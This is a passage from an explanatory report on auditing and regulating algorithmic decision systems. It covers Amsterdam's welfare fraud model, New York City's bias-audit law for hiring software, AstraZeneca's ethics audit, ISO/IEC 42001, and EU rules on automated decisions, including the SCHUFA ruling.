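| Proper appeals use up the savings | Defendants can't correct the data behind their COMPAS scores | Partial fit: staff could explain the scores, but had to recheck every flag |
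| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Defendants can guess which answers on a questionnaire will lower their risk | No sign of this in a short pilot |

Wang and colleagues argue that the public has accepted these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that fails to deliver them has lost its justification. Unlike Danaher's argument, theirs doesn't rely on a particular theory of legitimacy. They think everyone should presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer has answered each objection. At present, an agency usually starts using a system first, and campaigners then have to prove that it does harm.

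Developers could reply that the evidence is weaker than it appears. The eight systems are not a random sample, and more than half of the 56 entries in the paper's comparison rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the limited evidence mostly to company secrecy and a lack of research. They are probably right, but missing evidence doesn't show that a system is bad, and is a better argument for making developers disclose more.

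Smart Check also only partly fits the definition. It estimated whether an application already contained a problem, which an investigator could then check, whereas COMPAS estimates what a defendant might do over the next two years. Smart Check's training labels also depended partly on human judgements, and Wang and colleagues place models that learn from such judgements in a separate category.

Supporters of prediction, including the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, compare some policy decisions to taking an umbrella, where you need to know only whether it will rain because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues respond that such cases are very rare, and that a higher bail amount, for example, can make reoffending more likely. But choosing which applications to check is rather like the umbrella case, since an investigation doesn't change whether the form was correct.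 Wang and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against predicting crimes than against looking for mistakes in paperwork.

Choosing people without an algorithm can also produce unequal errors. Suppose Amsterdam had checked a random 20% of the people in groups A and B. Everyone without errors would have had the same 20% chance of being checked, but 30% of the checks in group A would have found errors, compared with 10% in group B. A lottery would therefore not achieve equal precision. Caseworkers' decisions involve the same conflict between measures of fairness, although their managers seldom measure it.

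Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries as one alternative to prediction, along with simpler models, published rules and reforms that increase the supply of the scarce resource. Choosing welfare checks by lottery can't single out migrants or single mothers, and it would also show the city how common errors are in each group. But it would find fewer errors than a good model, and the city would investigate more people unnecessarily for each error it found. Whether a lottery is better depends on how good the model is, and Smart Check performed poorly enough that a lottery was clearly the better choice.

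A less sweeping approach is to judge each system separately. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for a team to discuss before it builds anything, such as whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable. These questions might have helped Amsterdam, because it could have recognised the problems with its unusual training data and subjective labels at the start.

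It seems right to demand that developers justify their systems, even if some predictive systems turn out to be acceptable. Amsterdam partly met this demand by setting its own tests and accepting the result. But the city also decided which groups to test and whether welfare recipients' objections counted, so the people with the most to lose had no power to reject the system.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens to the people a model flags. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied for it. Such a model could have many of Smart Check's statistical problems, but a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter offering help instead of a visit from an investigator.

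## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check for bias and dropped it when the results were poor. Private employers have less reason to look for bias in their own software, since anything they find could help a rejected applicant sue them. New York City has therefore required such tests since July 2023. Its Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Few employers have published an audit, and the law lets them keep using a tool whatever the audit finds.

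### What employers have to do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to help an employer decide whom to hire or promote. This can include a program that ranks CVs before any interviews. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ, explains that for the law to apply, the job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Employers may use unaudited software to search CV databases and invite people to apply, because those people aren't candidates yet.

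An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each group and the date the employer began using the tool. The summary must stay there for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that they use the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the bill that became the law, lets candidates ask in writing what data the tool collects and where the data come from, and gives the employer 30 days to answer.

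Under the city's rules, the notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Candidates who dislike the software may therefore have to apply elsewhere, unless another law helps them, for example because they have a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates the rules when it describes the notice as telling candidates about a right to "opt out".

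The New York City Council set a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The Rules of the City of New York set standard fines of $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that. A full year at the top rate would cost about $547,500, which a large bank could easily afford. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement is a separate violation, so the real maximum is unclear.

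### How the city narrowed the definition

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Most people would probably think that a score which every recruiter reads gives substantial assistance. But NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to an employer that does one of these things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
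- gives the output more weight than any other single factor;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Two employers could buy the same software and weight its score differently. One might give the score 40% and experience and the interview 30% each, while the other gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each. Only the first would need an audit, although a bad score could keep someone from getting the job at either company. Nobody outside the company can check these weights, and many recruiters never put a number on how much a score influences them.

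Canada's directive on automated decisions covers any system that assists an official's judgement, so a similar rule would cover both employers. New York's first proposal drew comments from employers, software vendors and campaigners, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition. It is reasonable to spare employers the cost of auditing software that hardly affects anyone, but a score that makes up 30% of a decision has a larger effect than that.

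Under the law's definition, an employer should need an audit if a program discards 900 of 1,000 applications before a recruiter opens any of them, because the employer is relying on the program's output alone at that stage. Some employers have posted statements that they don't rely "solely" on such tools, but that isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the proportion of its applicants who go forward to the next stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

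| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.65 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The ratio for women in the table is 0.65. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to select 32 women instead of 26. The rule is only a rough guide, and a ratio of 0.65 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but it would be a good starting point for a lawyer building a case.

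Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audits. The city's rules include an invented audit of a "culture fit" score in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the software. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the department that enforces the audit requirement does not enforce those laws and refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

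Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined ratios can show bias that doesn't appear in the separate ones, but they can be very unstable when a group is small. The invented audit has only 12 Asian women, three of whom got high scores. A fourth high score would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native Americans and Pacific Islanders often do.

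Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of all the applicants, calculates the proportion of each group that scored above it, and divides each proportion by the highest one. The result can be very misleading, because employers rarely interview everyone in the top half. In the next table, an employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores.

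| | Applicants | Above the median | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 52 | 15 |
| Women | 100 | 48 | 5 |
| **Women's ratio** | | **0.92** | **0.33** |

The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92, even though men were three times as likely as women to get an interview. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure the gaps between groups at every point in the score range.

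### What the ratio misses

The audits don't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, settled its first case about biased hiring software. The software automatically rejected older applicants, but it could still have received a perfect result in a New York audit.

The ratio also does not measure validity, which is whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1 in any large sample. The ratio does not show whether the tool wrongly rejects good candidates from one group more often than from another, either. Checking that would require one of the other fairness measures that Amsterdam considered.

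Another weakness is that auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but there is no minimum share. For example, ten employers might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. If nine of them select 40 men and 40 women, and the tenth selects 40 men and 20 women, the tenth employer's own impact ratio is 0.5. The pooled figures are 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.95, which is close to parity.

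Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Missing answers can change the results a lot. If an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. But if another 50 rejected applicants left the question blank and all were women, the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked sex or race data for some applicants, and a few lacked it for most. When they assumed that all these applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They considered that assumption unrealistic. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

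### Null compliance

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits from 391 employers as a keen job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and the documents they found were in odd places such as website footers.

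The study doesn't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the legal definition. It might also have commissioned an audit and hidden the report somewhere obscure, or decided not to publish it. An outsider can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count only the employers that comply.

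The researchers asked employers to correct any mistakes. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, according to *Null Compliance*. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers have also avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools doesn't necessarily help applicants, because no law makes employers measure the bias of their human recruiters, the way Amsterdam measured the bias of its caseworkers.

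The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about warehouses or restaurants. But Gerchick and colleagues later searched more widely, for more than a year, and also found few audits. They located 44 reports, some covering several tools or jobs, for a total of 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry survey found that nearly all of these companies use software to manage applications.

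### Why the published results may look too good

The Cornell study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. These reports may not be typical. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to post it.

Those clients may have been acting rationally. Publishing a bad audit gives evidence to the EEOC and to rejected applicants who might sue, whereas hiding it risks a modest fine from a city that seldom checks. Publishing is riskier still because the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can't defend itself by pointing out that its tool passed.

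The larger collection had worse results, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of its audits. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so this contradicts the earlier count less than it first appears to. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

Even these results are hard to interpret. About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful audit. The city has set no standards for such data. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the audit didn't measure how the software treats real people.

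### Who performs the audits and who pays

Employers choose and pay their own auditors, or rely on an audit the software vendor commissioned. An auditor can't have helped build or sell the tool, can't work for the employer or vendor during the audit, and can't have a financial interest in either. But these rules allow the auditor to depend on the same client for next year's fee. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

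The market is small. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, and three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) had produced more than half of the reports. Employers that published audits in both 2023 and 2024 almost always kept the same auditor. This can be innocent, since a familiar auditor is cheaper and quicker, but auditors who want to keep a client have a reason to be lenient, as Canada's peer reviewers do. One auditor's reports stated whether each tool had "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no published report in which it had failed a tool.

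Companies also pay the accountants who check their finances, but those accountants need a licence and follow detailed common standards. Bias auditors have much more freedom. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city largely leaves it to the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A strict auditor and a lenient one could therefore both obey the law and reach very different conclusions about the same tool.

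Some auditors themselves want better rules. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas.ai, built software that automates these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they report problems with the law's data requirements, its coverage of different groups and the impact ratio.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

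In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an examination of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years, and called the enforcement "ineffective".

The city relied on complaints, so the state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the three largest bias auditors, which would gain business from stricter enforcement.

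The city had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how employers had posted the results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the experts available at the city's technology office.

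The city took the names of these 32 companies from researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had looked for employers with published audits. The sample therefore came from the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply. The review did not cover companies that had ignored the law altogether, which are presumably the bigger problem.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to find out why so few people complained, to search for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to investigate all the possible violations the state had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread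 non-compliance.

The point about resources is fair, but the other argument is weak. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and the few who did complain by phone might not have reached the right office. A department that waits for complaints therefore won't find much evidence. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the city no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does.

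Gerchick and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which employers would file an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city would publish all the audits on one website. This would spare researchers hundreds of hours of searching and stop employers from overwriting old results, as some have done. It wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover them. To catch those employers, the city would need a broader definition, or inspectors who ask companies how they choose candidates.

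### A tougher regulator in 2026

The city replied before Sam Levine took over the department around the start of 2026. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and was known for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

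The department now has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Law firms have a commercial interest in predicting trouble, and most of the alert's advice is about prices, subscriptions and customer service. The department may deal with those areas before it turns to hiring software.

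The New York City Council has not settled on a stronger audit law. Its *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. The research could eventually support a broader law, but the 2026 law adds no duties for employers for now.

### The Workday lawsuit and the rules in other states

Rejected applicants can also sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. Workday denies that its software discriminates and argued that employers, not Workday, make the hiring decisions. In 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40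 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

Unlike Local Law 144, the lawsuit against Workday covers age and disability and targets the vendor whose software many employers share, and the court can order Workday to hand over internal documents. But the lawsuit is slow and expensive, and it depended on one man noticing a pattern in his rejections. The preliminary rulings don't establish that the software is biased.

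Since 1 January 2026, amendments to Illinois's human rights act have required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and have prohibited using it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Unlike New York City's law, the amendments don't require an audit. Illinois applicants therefore have a clearer right not to be discriminated against by software, but usually won't have any published figures to help them prove discrimination.

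Colorado's 2024 law required both developers and users of high-risk AI, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to carry out impact assessments. Businesses objected, and in 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026.

In California, rules that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes how the state's regulators are paying more attention to these tools. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its software, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. A careful employer can therefore use its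 tests to defend itself, whereas a published audit in New York is mostly useful to people making claims against the employer.

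## AstraZeneca's voluntary audit of its AI ethics principles

New York employers must have a bias audit, though they can choose the auditor. No law required the drug company AstraZeneca to have its use of AI examined, but it hired an outside firm to do so in late 2021. The firm spent 14 weeks checking whether AstraZeneca was following ethics principles that the company had written itself, but did not test any AI models.

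### What an ethics-based audit checks

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) define an ethics-based audit as a structured check of whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles. The entity can be a person, a department or a piece of software. The principles require more than the law does, so a company can fail the audit without doing anything illegal.

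Such an audit goes further than publishing a list of principles, because the organisation has to show that it follows them. But the auditor doesn't choose the principles. Mökander, Morley and colleagues would accept any set that is coherent and justifiable, so the audit is easier for a company that promises very little.

An audit of governance procedures is very different from an audit of a model's behaviour. Suppose a drug company uses a model to sort reports of side effects, so that its staff read the most serious ones first.

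| | Governance audit | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Policies, documents and interviews with staff | Code, data or the model's outputs |
| A typical question | Who checks the reports that the model ranks low? | How many serious reports does the model rank low? |
| A problem it could find | Nobody has compared the results for different languages | The model misses 5% of serious reports in English and 15% in Spanish |
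| A problem it could miss | The model is bad at reading Spanish | Nobody is responsible for retesting the model after an update |

Each kind of audit can miss what the other would find, so Mökander, Morley and colleagues recommend combining them.

### AstraZeneca's principles

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees at the time and used AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published five principles: the company's use of data and AI should be private and secure; explainable and transparent; fair; accountable; and human-centric and socially beneficial.

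AstraZeneca's principles are vague in the way that Mittelstadt criticised. For example, the company promised to treat people "fairly and equitably" but did not choose a measure of fairness, which Amsterdam had to do for its welfare model.

AstraZeneca tried to make the principles more specific. It wrote a compliance document and an online guide for developers, and set up a service to advise staff and a board to review high-risk uses. About four full-time employees coordinated this work in 2020 and 2021.

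### The audit in 2021

Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, describe how AstraZeneca prepared for and underwent the audit. They followed the work for 12 months, joining weekly meetings and reading working documents. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each. The auditor was a large professional services firm, which they had agreed not to name.

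The auditing firm examined how AstraZeneca governed AI across the company, then looked more closely at selected projects. It used interviews and sample documents for both. AstraZeneca's employees spent about 2,000 hours on the audit, or roughly one person's working year.

The auditors asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using checklists. Mökander and Floridi thought the best moments came when the auditors and the company's own experts argued about how to measure qualities like fairness. But some employees were surprised that nobody looked at the models, and one told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

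That employee had a point, although Mökander and Floridi defend the approach. A governance audit doesn't require access to secret code or patients' data, and it can improve systems that the company hasn't built yet. They accept that such an audit can't establish how a self-learning system affects people over time.

### What proved difficult

AstraZeneca first had to decide which systems the principles covered. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. The company gave up on a definition and listed examples instead. The principles covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test used during data analysis.

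This is a sensible solution, because it depends on what a system does to people rather than how sophisticated it is. But the examples didn't amount to a complete list of AstraZeneca's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the company's business areas to suggest projects for closer examination. A manager with a troublesome project had a reason to suggest a different one. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone did this, but the auditors couldn't have ruled it out.

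AstraZeneca's business areas operated independently, and their staff understood risk differently. Researchers who worked with patients' data thought mainly of harm to patients and breaches of privacy, while sales staff thought of contracts and money. Mökander and Floridi recommend checking legal compliance in the same way everywhere and adapting broader questions about risk to each area. In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, which also discusses AstraZeneca, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) consider uniform compliance checks impractical in some multinationals and recommend a harmonised risk audit for every area.

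Another problem was that AstraZeneca's rules called for robust and inclusive training data, but the company couldn't see the data behind systems it had bought from suppliers. When the auditors asked about one such system, an employee replied, "I don't know to be honest." If a company applies its principles only to what it builds, its managers can avoid them by outsourcing the riskiest projects.

AstraZeneca spent more than six months agreeing on the text of its principles and another year telling employees about them. When the auditors arrived, employees in some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document.

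The company also struggled to measure whether any of this made its systems more ethical. It could count how many teams had followed a procedure, but staff may then work to raise the count. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of such measures is to get people to discuss ethics while they design a system. These discussions may well be useful, but the company still cannot tell whether patients are better off.

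### What the study could not show

Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the audit, not to measure its effects. They don't identify any system that AstraZeneca changed or withdrew because of it, and they didn't study patients or anyone else the systems affected. The best evidence of an effect is that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up procedures. One interviewee worried that staff were concentrating on the audit instead of "the right thing".

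AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, through the University of Oxford. The researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to produce results the company likes, and say they agreed clear boundaries with AstraZeneca. Three AstraZeneca employees who had led the work on AI governance co-authored the *Challenges and Best Practices* paper. The study is frank about the company's difficulties, which makes it more credible, but the researchers saw only what the company was willing to show them.

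Mökander and Floridi argue that companies have a financial reason to pay for audits, since a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. This is a good argument for examining software early, but a weaker one for an audit that does not examine the software.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A company that wants a similar audit today can use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international organisations, ISO and IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for controlling its use of AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. It must also assess the impact of systems that could seriously affect people. But the standard doesn't define which risks are unacceptable, as *Bridging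 AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out, so the organisation has to look to its contracts, the law or its own judgement.

ISO does not inspect anyone. Private certification firms do this, and the process runs as follows, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026):

1. Auditors read the organisation's documents.
2. They check that it has put the documented procedures into practice, and the firm issues a certificate.
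3. They return for a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years.
4. In the fourth year, the organisation has to be certified again.

The main American alternative is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It groups its advice under four headings: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out how a system will be used and whom it could harm), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). The framework is voluntary and has no official certificate, so an organisation can claim to follow it without official confirmation.

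### What a certificate leaves untested

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a documented process for managing AI risks and that auditors have examined it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The drug company in the earlier example could get a certificate while its model missed 15% of the serious reports in Spanish.

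For that problem, an assessor would need to examine the model itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the standard with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire that assessors work through step by step for a single system.

A certificate may also cover only part of a company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced one in November 2024 for four services: a platform for building AI applications, a workplace assistant, and tools that extract text from documents and transcribe speech. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. That result reflects well on Amazon's procedures, but the services may still have made mistakes. Welfare claimants would also learn little from it about a fraud model that their city had built on Amazon's platform, because the city would have chosen the data,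 the cut-off score and what happened to the people the model flagged.

Customers can find it hard to tell what an ISO 42001 certificate means. The standard has 38 controls, on matters such as data and suppliers, and an organisation can exclude some of them if it justifies this in a separate document. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) notes that the certificate doesn't show which controls the holder excluded, and that certification firms could sell certificates for about 19 months before ISO and IEC published specific rules for those firms in July 2025. Tesseract sells checks on suppliers' claims about AI, so it benefits from doubts about certificates, but a customer can test both points by asking for the list of exclusions and the certifier's accreditation date.

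### Uptake and effects

The best-known certificate holders are technology companies. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, lists Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark".

Few organisations are certified so far. There is no official count, but NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 by mid-2026. By comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older information security standard.

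Organisations that already follow the security standard can build on their existing procedures. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a British logistics company, matched the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to the procedures it already had and adapted them. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues advise this approach, which is cheaper than starting again. But security procedures mostly protect an organisation and its data, so they may not prompt anyone to ask whether a job applicant or claimant was treated fairly.

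There is very little evidence about effects. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, in logistics and in clinics, that reported greater resilience, a better reputation and more customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These benefits go to the organisation, whose reputation could improve even if its model treated people no better than before, so a critic of voluntary audits would also expect these findings.

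### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics use the term "ethics-washing" for making an organisation look more ethical than it is. Mökander, Morley and colleagues call this "ethics bluewashing". They also warn of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks principles to fit what it already does, and "ethics lobbying", in which it uses ethics to delay necessary laws.

AstraZeneca's audit is vulnerable to the charge. The company wrote the principles and paid the auditor, its business areas suggested the projects, and the audience was its own management. Mökander and Floridi also mention that publishing ethics principles strengthened its brand. Such weaknesses are common. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that private-sector audits tend to lack external reporting, measures of success and much stakeholder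 involvement.

Defenders can reply that outside audits also fail if an organisation can't account for its own systems. If a government inspector had visited AstraZeneca in 2021, the company could not have provided a full list of its AI systems or the training data for some of those it had bought. Dutch state auditors met the same problem at the passport-photo agency, which could not test its supplier's algorithm. An audit that makes a company find out what systems it has and who is responsible for them will therefore make a later inspection more useful. A dishonest company can also cheat an outside test. Mökander, Morley and colleagues recall that Volkswagen installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during official tests.

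This is a good reason for companies to audit themselves, but not for governments to rely on voluntary audits alone. Mökander, Morley and colleagues agree, and want regulators to keep the ultimate power to impose penalties and to authorise independent agencies to do the audits. They would also take away the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when a system fails, which would give auditors a strong reason to be strict with their clients.

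A voluntary check can lead to change. Amsterdam had no legal duty to abandon Smart Check, but carrying on would have been very awkward because it had tested the model on real applications and let journalists see the results. AstraZeneca's audit produced no comparable figures. The company could have answered much of the criticism by letting the auditors choose the projects and test a few models, and by publishing what they found.

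## European law on automated decisions and high-risk AI

AstraZeneca chose to have its use of AI audited and chose the principles itself. Two European Union laws give organisations less choice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk AI, including models used to help decide who receives welfare. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them by 16 months.

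### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions are met:

- there is a decision;
- the decision is based solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example of a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The article works as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. It doesn't mention AI, and would cover a formula like Robodebt's if the program raised debts without an official's involvement.

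There are three exceptions. An organisation can automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can at least give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

Welfare agencies mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, since claimants have no contract with them and can hardly refuse consent. A government can therefore pass a law permitting its own automated decisions, but that law must require sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a way for people to obtain human intervention.

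The word "solely" is a weakness. If an official has to click "approve" before a refusal goes out, the agency can say that a human made the decision. The EU's highest court has made this defence harder to use, at least when the official or company relies heavily on a score that someone else produced.

### SCHUFA and the credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to pay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

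If that was right, SCHUFA owed OQ no explanation because it hadn't decided anything. And the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

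The court didn't set a percentage at which a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. One bank refuses 980 of them, while the other looks at their payslips and refuses 400. The score clearly determines the result at the first bank, and probably doesn't at the second. A bank that refuses 800 would be harder to classify.

The ruling didn't end credit scoring. *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the press release on the ruling, explains that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies like SCHUFA produce them.

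The ruling's implications for welfare are less clear. If a ministry's model recommends refusals and a city's caseworkers accept almost all of them, the recommendation looks much like SCHUFA's score. If one agency both runs the model and makes the decisions, it could argue that the ruling was meant for cases in which a separate company holds the information. A fraud score that only sends a file to an inspector is further from the SCHUFA case, because the inspector may find nothing wrong. In its SyRI ruling, the Hague court left open whether such a score counts as an automated decision, and the SCHUFA ruling does not fully settle the question.

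### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, the information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

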